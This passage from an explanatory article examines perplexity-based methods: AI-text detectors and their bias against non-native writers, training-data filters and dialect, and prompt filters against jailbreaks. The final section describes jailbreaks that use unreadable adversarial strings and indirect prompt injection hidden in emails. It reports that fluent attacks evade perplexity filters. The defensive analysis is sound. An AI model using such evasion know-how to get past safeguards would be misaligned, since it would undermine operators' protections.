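| Essays by natives aged 16–18 | 2.85 | 28% | 24.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–21 | 2.34 | 85% | 80.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% |

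The word-based classifier is a naive Bayes model, which uses only the words in a text and how often each appears. RobeCzech is a Czech language model that the researchers trained further to recognise machine-written text, and Plagramme is a commercial detector. None of the three showed a consistent bias against learners.

The word-based classifier flagged 80.2% of the abstracts, so a detector can fail badly on a formulaic genre without computing perplexity. Within each collection, the detectors' scores correlated only weakly with average surprise (at most 0.2 on average), and Al Ali and colleagues concluded that the detectors do not depend largely on it. That doesn't rule out a link across collections. The word-based classifier flagged the most predictable collection far more often than the others, perhaps because formal writing tends to be predictable and also shares vocabulary with the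 machine-written texts in the classifier's training data.

The first version of RobeCzech appeared biased against learners because of how the native pupils' files were formatted. It wrongly flagged 47.6% of the learners' essays and 28.4% of the native pupils'. The native pupils' files contained non-breaking spaces, invisible characters that keep two words on the same line. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the false positive rate for native pupils rose to 57.6%, higher than the learners' rate. They then trained the detector on texts with random characters and spaces added, and the table shows the results for that version.

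Plagramme's results are the most relevant to actual use, but the researchers could test at most 100 texts from each collection. Its rates of 2% and 1% represent two essays and one essay. Samples of this size are enough to rule out a gap like the one in the TOEFL study, but not a gap of three or four percentage points.

### Larger samples of English learners

A test organisation can compare native and non-native speakers more fairly because everyone answers the same questions under the same conditions. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS studied essays from the GRE, a graduate school admission test that ETS runs. They trained their own detectors, which identified ChatGPT's essays with nearly 100% accuracy, and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

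Some of these detectors used GPT-2 perplexity as one of their inputs, so a detector can use perplexity without disadvantaging learners. This is probably because a detector trained on real answers from both groups learns not to treat plain vocabulary alone as a sign of machine writing. The result applies to detectors built for one test. A teacher who pastes homework into a general-purpose detector has no matched set of answers to train it on.

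*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. Most detectors were more likely to class the learners' essays as machine-written, but the effect was usually small. These are the results for seven of the detectors. The AUROC comes from a separate test on human and machine-written school essays, and the gap is the learners' average machine score minus the other pupils' average.

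| Detector | AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 0.48 | 0.180 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.67 | 0.143 |
| ZipPy | 0.26 | 0.135 |
| Glimpse | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| BiScope (essay version) | 0.81 | 0.016 |
| Binoculars | 0.91 | 0.010 |
| Desklib | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The three detectors with the largest gaps were also poor at recognising machine-written essays. ZipPy, which uses how well a text compresses as an indirect measure of predictability, usually ranked human essays as more machine-like than generated ones. Across all 16 detectors, those with a higher AUROC tended to make errors that depended less on the pupils' backgrounds (correlation of −0.49).

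The researchers also ran a regression that controlled for perplexity and length. Controlling for perplexity helps find other sources of bias, but it removes the mechanism that Liang and colleagues proposed. If a detector flags learners only because their essays have low perplexity, the regression will attribute the flags to perplexity and show no effect of being a learner. The gaps in the table don't have this problem because they are simple differences between averages.

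Seven detectors were significantly more likely to flag essays by non-White learners than the remaining essays, while only one was significantly more likely to flag essays by White learners. Part of this contrast may be due to sample size. Non-White learners wrote 9,443 essays and White learners wrote 1,221, so a gap of the same size would more easily reach significance in the larger group.

A detector can also look fair in one test and biased in another. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) ran four open detectors at their default thresholds on about 8,000 US school essays. Desklib, which had almost no gap in the larger study, recognised 77% of English learners' essays as human, compared with 85% of other pupils' essays. The figures for RADAR, another trained classifier, were 63% and 65%. Stowe and colleagues compared average scores, whereas Basu and colleagues counted verdicts. A small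 shift in scores can change many verdicts if a lot of essays score close to the threshold.

*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) found higher detection accuracy for non-native writers. The study used 5,138 essays by Asian learners of English and a small group of native speakers, along with machine-written versions that imitated each writer's background. Binoculars was right about 95% of the time for people who had learned English as a foreign language and 90% for native speakers. But the collection contained 12 machine-written texts for every human essay, so these figures mostly reflect how well the detector detected machine-written text and don't show which group it wrongly flagged more often.

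### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Comparing two versions of one person's text avoids the problem of mismatched groups. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 documents by non-native English writers from Wordvice, a company that sells professional editing. Each document came in two versions, one from before and one from after an editor had corrected it. More than half were academic manuscripts, and over a third were admission essays and similar documents. The researchers ran 13 detectors without adjusting them to this material. These are the shares that eight of them flagged among documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have written much of the text:

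| Detector | Type | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GLTR | Token statistics | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Compares with a baseline | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Compares with a baseline | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | Compares with a baseline | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
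| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Other tables in the paper give different rates for the same period, such as 21.9% instead of 16.7% for MAGE, but the overall pattern is the same.

The changes after editing are more informative than the rates. Plain log-likelihood and the other token statistics moved toward "machine", and they tended to move further when the editor had changed more of the text (a rank correlation of 0.29 for log-likelihood). This is expected if mistakes raise perplexity and an editor removes them. ChatGPT's rewriting of the TOEFL essays had the opposite effect because it replaced plain words with richer ones. Making a learner's English sound more native can therefore lower or raise perplexity, depending on how it is done.

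MAGE's and RADAR's scores moved toward "human" after editing, so these detectors must respond to something else in the text. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors. They were also smaller in documents from 2023 to 2025, possibly because many authors had already polished their drafts with AI tools.

The 99.8% rate for plain log-likelihood provides almost no information about non-native writing. The researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, this meant flagging every text with an average surprise below 5 nats, a perplexity of about 148. Nearly all fluent English falls below that cut-off, whoever wrote it. The originals' average score of 0.98 corresponds to roughly 3 nats, far below the cut-off.

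GLTR also flags most texts by other writers at a cut-off of 0.5. Li and Wan reproduce figures from RAID, a large detection benchmark, in which GLTR flagged 99.3% of general human texts at that cut-off but only 0.05% at 0.95. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.6% of the RAID texts at 0.5, compared with 93.1% of the manuscripts. That difference is so large that the researchers may have run the classifier differently.

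Park and colleagues also tested no machine-written texts, so they couldn't report a detection rate at the same threshold. Without one, the false positive rate can't show whether Binoculars was accurate on this material or flagged almost nothing. They had no manuscripts by native speakers either, so their study measures how editing affects scores but can't show whether non-native authors fare worse than native ones.

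Wordvice supplied the data, and one of the three researchers works there. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since its customers pay for polished English and could suffer if a detector flagged it. The study relies on the company's ban on AI rewriting as evidence that its editors did not use it. The paired design still makes the opposite shifts hard to dismiss, particularly in documents from before ChatGPT.

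### Which detectors show a bias

Detectors have improved on the TOEFL essays since 2023, but the gap between these and the American essays has not closed. When Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on Liang's two sets, it flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The best of the original seven detectors had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with average surprise on these texts, so low perplexity is unlikely to explain the remaining errors. The cause could be another feature of learners' English, or something specific to this set of essays.

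GPTZero reports a better result for its own product. Version 5.0 flagged none of 914 essays by English learners in a collection of US school essays, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. The company also reports no false positives in five other collections of learners' writing, but it tested only texts of at least 300 words, which excludes the short texts where Turnitin found its gap. Collections like these are also public, so a developer can train or tune a detector on them.

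The strongest evidence for bias concerns the detectors that Liang and colleagues evaluated on short English test essays in early 2023. A simple perplexity threshold would probably still disadvantage the writers of such essays, because the essays remain easier to predict than the American ones under a newer scoring model. On the Czech essays, the same kind of threshold would flag native pupils more often than learners, so being a non-native writer doesn't determine the direction of the error.

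The more accurate trained detectors mostly show small gaps on US school essays, but Plagramme, which had no consistent bias in Czech, showed a large gap on the TOEFL essays. A school that wants to check a detector for bias among its own students would have to compare false positive rates on essays that native and non-native speakers wrote for the same task, at a threshold where the detector still catches machine-written answers.

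## Training-data filters, dialect and repetitive junk

Developers also use perplexity to decide which texts a language model will learn from. A crawl of the web mixes ordinary writing with spam, menus, product lists and pages of broken characters, and people can't sort billions of pages by hand. High perplexity is again the usual warning sign. When a page is discarded by mistake, its writer never finds out, and the model learns less about that kind of writing.

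### How a perplexity filter sorts web pages

A typical filter works in three steps:

1. Train a small language model on a reference collection, such as Wikipedia.
2. Compute the perplexity of every web page under that model.
3. Rank the pages by perplexity and keep part of the ranking.

The third step leaves several options. The table applies three of them to six invented pages.

| Page | Perplexity | Keep lowest third | Keep lowest two thirds | Drop one page at each end |
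|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a software licence | 60 | kept | kept | dropped |
| Article about a river | 150 | kept | kept | kept |
| Cooking blog | 420 | dropped | kept | kept |
| Forum post in dialect | 900 | dropped | kept | kept |
| Product list from an online shop | 1,500 | dropped | dropped | kept |
| Broken characters | 40,000 | dropped | dropped | dropped |

CCNet, a pipeline that Wenzek and colleagues published in 2020, is the best-known early example. It scores pages with a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, using counts from Wikipedia. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists CCNet's cutoffs as the 33.3rd or 66.7th percentile, so a developer can keep either the third or the two thirds of pages that look most like Wikipedia.

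More recent pipelines often score text with a larger model. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared training data for a family of Chinese legal models by scoring documents with Qwen-3-4B-base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and dropping those with a perplexity above 30. They had found that such documents were often noisy or poorly suited to their training goals. They set no lower limit and kept low-perplexity text in the mix throughout training, assuming that it resembles the base model's original training data and so helps the model retain its earlier abilities.

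In *SynthCoder*, by contrast, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) dropped the 5% of code examples with the lowest perplexity as well as the 5% with the highest. They were selecting data to improve two existing models at code completion, and they reasoned that a model has little to learn from code it can already predict. Because perplexity depends on the model, they filtered the data separately for each model.

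The reference text used to train the small model matters as much as the cutoff. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner and colleagues, 2024) proposed training the small model on a sample of the crawl itself instead of on Wikipedia. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that keeps the half of the data nearest the median perplexity. A page then counts as normal if it is about as predictable as most of the crawl, whether or not it reads like an encyclopedia.

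### Legitimate text unlike the reference

A filter trained on Wikipedia gives high perplexity to text that differs from it, including useful pages. Lucy and colleagues studied which pages such filters favour. They collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page, used those pages to group the sites into 50 topics, and then used ten filters to score one other page from each site. One filter was a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia, like CCNet's.

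The perplexity filter ranked the topics in almost the same order as a program that only checks whether a text is in English (a rank correlation of 0.86). This was surprising because all the pages had already passed a check for English. Fashion and online shopping were among the topics with low English scores. The researchers read some of these pages and found product names and specifications. Such pages contain few complete sentences, so a model of encyclopedia prose predicts them badly. The perplexity filter therefore seems to partly measure how much continuous English prose a topic's pages contain. The correlation compares averages for whole topics, so it doesn't give an error rate for individual pages.

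Social groups also differ in how closely their writing resembles the reference text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* raises this problem for filters that use Wikipedia, books and newswire as their examples of good text. Second-language writers may use plainer vocabulary, which lowers perplexity, and make more mistakes, which raise it, so the net effect depends on the balance between the two. Dialect is a clearer case, because a dialect's grammar can be fully regular and still be rare in the reference text.

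In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how 16 filters score African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. In AAL, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. They compared it with White Mainstream English (WME), their term for the variety associated with White Americans and common on Wikipedia. Using an automatic classifier, they selected equal numbers of AAL and WME documents from RedPajama-v2, a large, lightly filtered collection of web pages. Each document had a probability of at least 0.8 of being in its assigned variety. They then put each filter's scores on a common scale and compared the averages for the two varieties.

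Thirteen of the 16 filters gave AAL the worse average score, which makes them more likely to remove it. Only one filter uses perplexity, which it computes with an n-gram model trained on Wikipedia. The others are classifiers that detect English, toxic language or similarity to chosen sources, and language models that rate a text's quality. The overall result is therefore evidence about quality filters in general.

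The perplexity filter was probably one of the 13. Deas and colleagues point out that two of the three exceptions, both classifiers, used Wikipedia as an example of good text. The perplexity filter's model also learned from Wikipedia, so they would presumably have counted it too if it had been the third exception. The two Wikipedia classifiers favoured the AAL sample, so a Wikipedia reference doesn't always lead to the same bias.

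A serious weakness is that the researchers selected the AAL documents with a classifier that performed poorly on C4, another web collection. Three native speakers of AAL checked documents the classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of AAL in only 31% of the documents to which it gave a probability of AAL between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of rap artists. If the RedPajama-v2 sample was similar, the filters may have been rejecting keyword spam as much as dialect. The researchers also compared average scores, which don't show how many documents a filter would remove at a given cutoff.

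A second experiment used AAL from known sources: transcripts of conversations, tweets, and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. The transcripts probably contain less slang and unconventional spelling, so dialect grammar may not be the main reason filters reject AAL from the web. But the experiment had no matching WME conversations or tweets, so it can't measure the effect of dialect itself.

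### Measured perplexity on African American Language

More direct measurements come from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which uses 17,479 tweets in AAL and a version of each in standard English. The paper splits each text in two and measures the perplexity of the second part given the first. These are the results for six open models on a test set of 2,000 pairs:

| Model | AAL tweets | Standard versions | Ratio |
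|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.7 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 82.8 | 23.3 | 3.6 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | 85.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 123.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 133.4 | 56.3 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 142.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 |

An English pipeline that used one of these models with LegalOne's cutoff of 30 would drop a text with the average perplexity for AAL in all six cases, but would keep a text with the average perplexity for standard English in five of them.

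Dialect doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two versions differ in other ways. A tweet can easily combine AAL grammar, as in "He be driving every night", with noisy spelling, as in "he drivs evry nite", which has standard grammar. Google's Gemini also wrote all the standard versions, and text from a language model tends to have low perplexity whatever the dialect. To check that the meaning was preserved, the researchers had Gemini translate the standard versions back into AAL. Comparing the perplexity of these back-translations and the standard versions would be fairer, since Gemini wrote both.

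There is some evidence that grammar contributes. The study measured how strongly each model preferred the standard continuation, and grouped the tweets by the AAL features they contained. Every model's preference was strongest for clause-level constructions, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". It was weaker, but still present, for verb forms such as the habitual "be". A tweet with a double negative may also contain unusual spellings, so this comparison doesn't fully separate grammar from spelling. The score also uses total log-probability, so longer continuations can produce larger differences.

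All six models gave the standard continuation lower perplexity, even after an opening in AAL. The opening should have made further AAL less surprising, so the models not expecting the dialect at first can't fully explain the gap.

### Repetitive pages that look predictable

Repetition is very common on the raw web. When Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) removed documents with too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases from a sample of a web crawl, only 45% of the text was left (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*). A perplexity filter can keep repetitive pages, because a transformer predicts later copies of a passage from the first.

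How badly a filter makes this mistake depends on its scoring model. A 5-gram model predicts each token from only the four before it, using fixed counts, so it gives the tenth copy of a random string about the same probability as the first. CCNet's 5-gram model should therefore still reject repeated gibberish that a newer transformer would accept. But it also gives each copy of a repeated ordinary sentence about the same score as a single one, so repetition alone wouldn't lead it to reject the text.

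The next table illustrates this with 20-token texts. The transformer's values for the random string come from the earlier example, and the rest are invented on the same pattern. The last column gives the average logarithm of each token's frequency in the whole crawl.

| Text | Transformer perplexity | 5-gram perplexity | Average log frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string, once | 22,026 | 22,026 | −12 |
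| Random string, ten copies | 2.8 | about 22,026 | −12 |
| Ordinary sentence, once | 20.1 | 148 | −7 |
| Ordinary sentence, ten copies | 1.4 | about 148 | −7 |

Token frequency ignores context entirely, so copying has no effect on it. Seo and colleagues built a filter on this measure. If f(x) is the share of all tokens in the crawl that are x, the filter computes two numbers for a document of N tokens:

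$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log f(x_i), \qquad \sigma = \text{standard deviation of } f(x_1),\dots,f(x_N)$$

It then finds the median of each number across all documents and discards those furthest from either median. The idea is that normal sentences mix very common words, such as "the" and "is", with rarer ones in fairly stable proportions.

The connection with perplexity follows from splitting a token's log-probability in two:

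$$\log p(x_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}) = \log f(x_i) + \log\frac{p(x_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})}{f(x_i)}$$

The first term depends only on how common the token is, and the second on how much the context helps to predict it. Repetition raises the second term, which the frequency filter leaves out. An attacker or a fault in a web page therefore can't improve a text's score by repeating it, but the filter also can't detect the repetition. A sensible sentence copied a thousand times has exactly the same μ and σ as a single copy.

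Seo and colleagues looked at extreme pages that only one of the measures had flagged. Perplexity flagged pages that looked like normal sentences but were meaningless. The average frequency flagged pages made up mostly of line breaks or spaces, which are very common tokens, and pages of special characters or foreign text. The standard deviation flagged long lists of nouns with no sentence structure. The perplexity filter missed the pages flagged by the other two measures, even though it discarded pages with either very high or very low perplexity. A page can have moderate perplexity if its hard-to-predict and easy-to-predict stretches cancel out, as they do in three copies of a random string.

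The two approaches still agree fairly often. When each discarded 10% of the documents, the average-frequency filter discarded nearly half of those that the perplexity filter did.

### Results on 20 benchmarks

To compare the filters, Seo and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on data from Dolma, a large open collection that consists mostly of web pages. Each filter had to choose half of a 6-billion-token sample. They tested the models on 20 benchmarks and rescaled the scores so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. These are the results for models with 1.5 billion parameters:

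| Benchmarks | Random half | Perplexity filter | Frequency filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 5.52 | 9.98 | 9.53 |
| Common sense | 0.44 | 11.91 | 11.27 |
| Language understanding | 6.14 | 7.34 | 10.31 |
| Symbolic problems | 13.22 | 7.91 | 11.13 |
| Reading comprehension | 3.59 | 3.96 | 3.79 |
| Average | 5.78 | 8.22 | 9.20 |

The frequency filter had the best average, but the perplexity filter was slightly ahead in three of the five categories. The frequency filter's overall lead comes from the other two, language understanding and symbolic problems, which include mathematics and programming. On symbolic problems, the perplexity filter did much worse than no filter. Seo and colleagues suggest that it removed small but valuable portions of mathematics and code. If so, this is another case of discarding legitimate text because it is unusual.

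All the scores are close to chance, as expected for small models with little training. The researchers repeated the comparison of the two filters with models of up to 3 billion parameters and twice as much training, and the frequency filter still did better.

The perplexity filter took 27 hours on eight GPUs, about 108 times as long as the frequency filter, which took 15 minutes and needs only ordinary processors. Of the perplexity filter's 216 GPU hours, 160 went into training the reference model and 56 into scoring the data.

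Filtering by token frequency can also remove minority writing. Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese text into an English collection. When the Chinese portion was 1% of the size of the English, a filter based on average token frequency marked nearly all of it as noise. Once it passed 20%, the filter flagged Chinese text no more often than random selection would. They see this as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a few pages. But a developer who wants a rare language or dialect in the training data has to add more of it or exempt it from the filter. AAL would probably be flagged less often than Chinese was, because it shares most of its vocabulary with other English.

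### The case for perplexity pruning

Despite these errors, perplexity filters can improve a model. In the Dolma experiment, the larger model's average score was 8.22 when it was trained on the filtered half of the data and 5.78 when it was trained on a random half. Two established methods that select text resembling chosen sources scored 7.09 and 7.56. Seo and colleagues describe Ankner and colleagues' method as the strongest known before their own. Seo and colleagues kept half of the data because Ankner and colleagues had found that this proportion worked best.

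The benefit depends on the model and the data. For a model with 137 million parameters, the perplexity filter raised the Dolma average only from 4.96 to 5.26, and both of the older methods did better. On a code dataset, the filter raised the larger model's average from 9.51 to 11.21 but lowered the smaller model's from 10.15 to 9.82.

A perplexity band that suits one collection may not suit another. In a raw crawl, the pages with the highest perplexity are mostly broken characters and spam, so removing them loses little useful text. In an already cleaned collection, they may be poetry, technical writing and dialect. Low-perplexity pages can likewise be repetitive junk in one collection and useful reference text in another. Mohri and colleagues also cite a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that looser perplexity filters help when training data is scarce.

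### When unfiltered data wins

Mohri and colleagues asked whether developers with enough computing power need to filter training data at all. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter required a few common English words and kept 50% of the text. The strictest was the full pipeline used to build the DCLM-Baseline training set, and it kept 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data many times where necessary, and measured the models' average surprise on three cleaner collections of text.

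With little computing power, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results, but for models with at least 330 million parameters it eventually gave the best. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that it would ever do better on unfiltered text than with the four milder filters. Removing only repetitive documents was not the best choice at any level of computing power, so it did not justify the loss of data.

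The researchers then deliberately added junk to the sample. In one test, they mixed in extra web documents whose words had been shuffled. Small models got worse, but after enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled documents. Their explanation is that shuffled documents still show which words belong together, and that a larger model can learn to separate shuffled text from normal text. Strings of random letters did not help in the same way, but they did less harm to larger models.

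None of the five filters uses perplexity, so the study doesn't directly test the methods in this section. The result is also far from current practice. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered data would start to outperform data from one of the standard filters at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far (5 × 10²⁶). They expect filtering to remain important whenever computing power is the limit. Their experiments also left out the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant.

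They do expect that enough fluent documents stating something false, such as that the capital of France is Copenhagen, would harm even a large model. In a brief check of four subjects, they found far more web documents supporting the correct answers to test questions than contradicting them. A perplexity filter would be poor at catching fluent false documents, as it was with the fabricated citations that Tyagi and colleagues tested.

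## Perplexity filters on prompts to AI systems

Developers can place a perplexity filter between users and a chatbot to catch the unreadable strings that some automated attacks add to harmful requests. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, either overall or within a short window of text. Because most prompts are harmless, even a low false positive rate means blocking many ordinary users.

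### Why prompt length matters

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 machine-generated attack prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts scored above 1,000, and all those with an unreadable string scored above 200. A few ended in a row of exclamation marks instead and scored below 18, as expected of repeated text. Alon and Kamfonas ignored these because they did not work as attacks.

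Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially those with foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. People often send a chatbot just "continue" or "thanks", which makes sense after the earlier messages but is hard to predict without them. Some one-word messages had no perplexity value, probably because the calculation skips the first token.

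The attack prompts were longer because each contained a complete request as well as the string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. Such a classifier can treat a perplexity of 5,000 as probably harmless in a two-token prompt but suspicious in a 60-token one. They compared the classifier with plain thresholds using the F2 score, which resembles F1 but penalises missed attacks more than false alarms.

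| Method | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-generated attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. A perplexity filter does not flag fluent harmful requests as abnormal.

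The F2 scores imply at most two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts, compared with between 20 and 90 for the threshold of 1,000. Real traffic would probably produce more false alarms, because two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from one collection of training instructions and only 4% were messages people had sent to a chatbot.

### Choosing the threshold

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* set its thresholds using AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. For the filter that scores whole requests, the threshold was the highest perplexity of any request without an added string. For the windowed filter, it was the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those requests. Neither filter therefore flags a plain harmful request from the collection.

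They tested five chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of the prompts with unreadable strings, and the windowed filter let through none. These are the shares of ordinary instructions that passed:

| Scoring model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco | 94.3% | 83.9% |
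| ChatGLM | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | 93.7% | 91.1% |

The filters wrongly blocked an average of 6.3% and 8.9% of ordinary instructions. The rate for the windowed filter ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, although the researchers set every threshold by the same rule.

A threshold equal to the highest perplexity in a collection of requests depends on a single request. If 99 requests have perplexities below 300 and one has 900, that one request raises the threshold from below 300 to 900. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of safety filters for language models, applied the same rule to a different collection, with Llama 2 as the scoring model. The filter caught 38% of the prompts with unreadable strings. An unusually high threshold could explain the lower rate, but the attack prompts were also different.

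In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI system retrieves, such as an email it has to summarise. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would flag 1% of harmless emails.

They compared the filter with two other checks on early versions of Gemini 1.5. One was a general safety classifier without extra training for this task. The other was self-reflection, which meant asking Gemini whether the material contained hidden instructions. The readable attacks came from two methods, so each of these two checks has two detection rates for them, one for each method.

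| Check | Gemini version | Unreadable attacks caught | Readable attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Flash | 75% | 0% and 0% | 1% |
| Perplexity filter | Pro | 69% | 0% and 0% | 1% |
| Safety classifier | Flash | 71% | 64% and 89% | 82% |
| Safety classifier | Pro | 96% | 98% and 96% | 31% |
| Self-reflection | Flash | 69% | 65% and 88% | 0% |
| Self-reflection | Pro | 100% | 100% and 99% | 2% |

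The perplexity filter caught most of the unreadable attacks and none of the readable ones. In a later test with Gemini 2.0, also at a 1% false positive rate, the most successful attack still worked more than 90% of the time. The safety classifier's false alarms probably occurred because the harmless emails were spam, which resembles the content the classifier had learned to reject.

The 1% rate applies only to text like those emails. The researchers warn that a single threshold and window length may not suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics are naturally hard to predict.

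### Two checks in NVIDIA's toolkit

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding safety controls to AI systems, still includes two perplexity checks. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, both use GPT-2 Large as the scoring model, and developers have to switch them on.

One check scores the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words, and blocks the prompt if either has a perplexity above 1,845.65. NVIDIA set this threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts containing unreadable strings. This choice guaranteed that the check would catch 49 of those 50 prompts, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch new attacks. Its false positive rate was only 0.04%, perhaps partly because it ignores short prompts.

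The other check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and blocks the prompt if the result is above 89.79. A prompt with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and is blocked, while one of the same length with a perplexity of 40 scores 50 and passes. This check therefore treats long, predictable text as suspicious, whereas the usual rule is to flag unpredictable text. It caught 31% of jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 7.4%. Many of the prompts it wrongly blocked resembled the standing instructions that developers write for chatbots.

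Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how customers can run the NeMo Guardrails toolkit on OpenShift AI, the company's platform for AI models. This makes the toolkit available to more businesses, but that doesn't show how many of them turn on its perplexity checks.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are hostile. A filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 950 hostile prompts. It would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the prompts it flagged would be hostile.

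The next table repeats the calculation with measured rates. The calculation assumes that all the hostile prompts are of the kind each filter's developers tested, and that the harmless prompts resemble the ones they used.

| Filter | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
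| Whole-prompt filter, average of five models | 99.8% | 6.29% | 998 | 62,837 | 1.6% |
| NVIDIA, beginning and end | 98% | 0.04% | 980 | 400 | 71% |
| NVIDIA, length divided by perplexity | 31.19% | 7.44% | 312 | 74,326 | 0.4% |

When attacks are this rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising the example filter's detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of flags that are correct, but cutting its false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 49%.

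The example filter does worse if most hostile prompts are fluent. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 hostile prompts contain unreadable strings, and the filter flags the other 900 no more often than harmless prompts. It would then catch about 104 and miss 896, and only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Alon and Kamfonas note the risk of alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many false warnings start ignoring them.

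### Other languages, encoded text and dialects

NVIDIA warns that both of its checks will produce significantly more false positives on code and on languages other than English, but gives no rates. Alon and Kamfonas also found high perplexity in short prompts with non-English words.

Perplexity isn't always high in other languages, though. The Llama 2 filter in *SoK* flagged none of 315 harmful requests in Bengali. One possible reason is that the tokeniser may split a single character of an unfamiliar script into several tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a three-character Chinese phrase that GPT-2 splits into six tokens. The later pieces of a character may be easy to predict from the earlier ones, which would lower perplexity. A threshold chosen on English text could therefore block harmless prompts in one language and let harmful ones through in another.

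Zychlinski and Kainan studied requests disguised with ciphers and other encodings. They compared about 20,000 English prompts with about 100,000 encoded versions and found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate the two groups. The average number of characters per token worked much better. For example, GPT-4o's tokeniser split a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens (4.8 characters per token) and its encoded version into 294 (2.1 characters per token).

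This measure was at least 99.7% accurate with each of four tokenisers, on the same prompts used to choose each tokeniser's best threshold. It needs no scoring model, so it takes almost no compute. However, ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, and distinguishing them from encoded English required a second tokeniser.

None of the evaluations of prompt filters described here measured false alarms by dialect, so the evidence on dialects is indirect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found higher perplexity for tweets in African American Language, which suggests that a prompt filter with a low threshold could block the dialect more often than standard English. NVIDIA's threshold of about 1,846 is far above the averages for those tweets, but it applies to a different scoring model.

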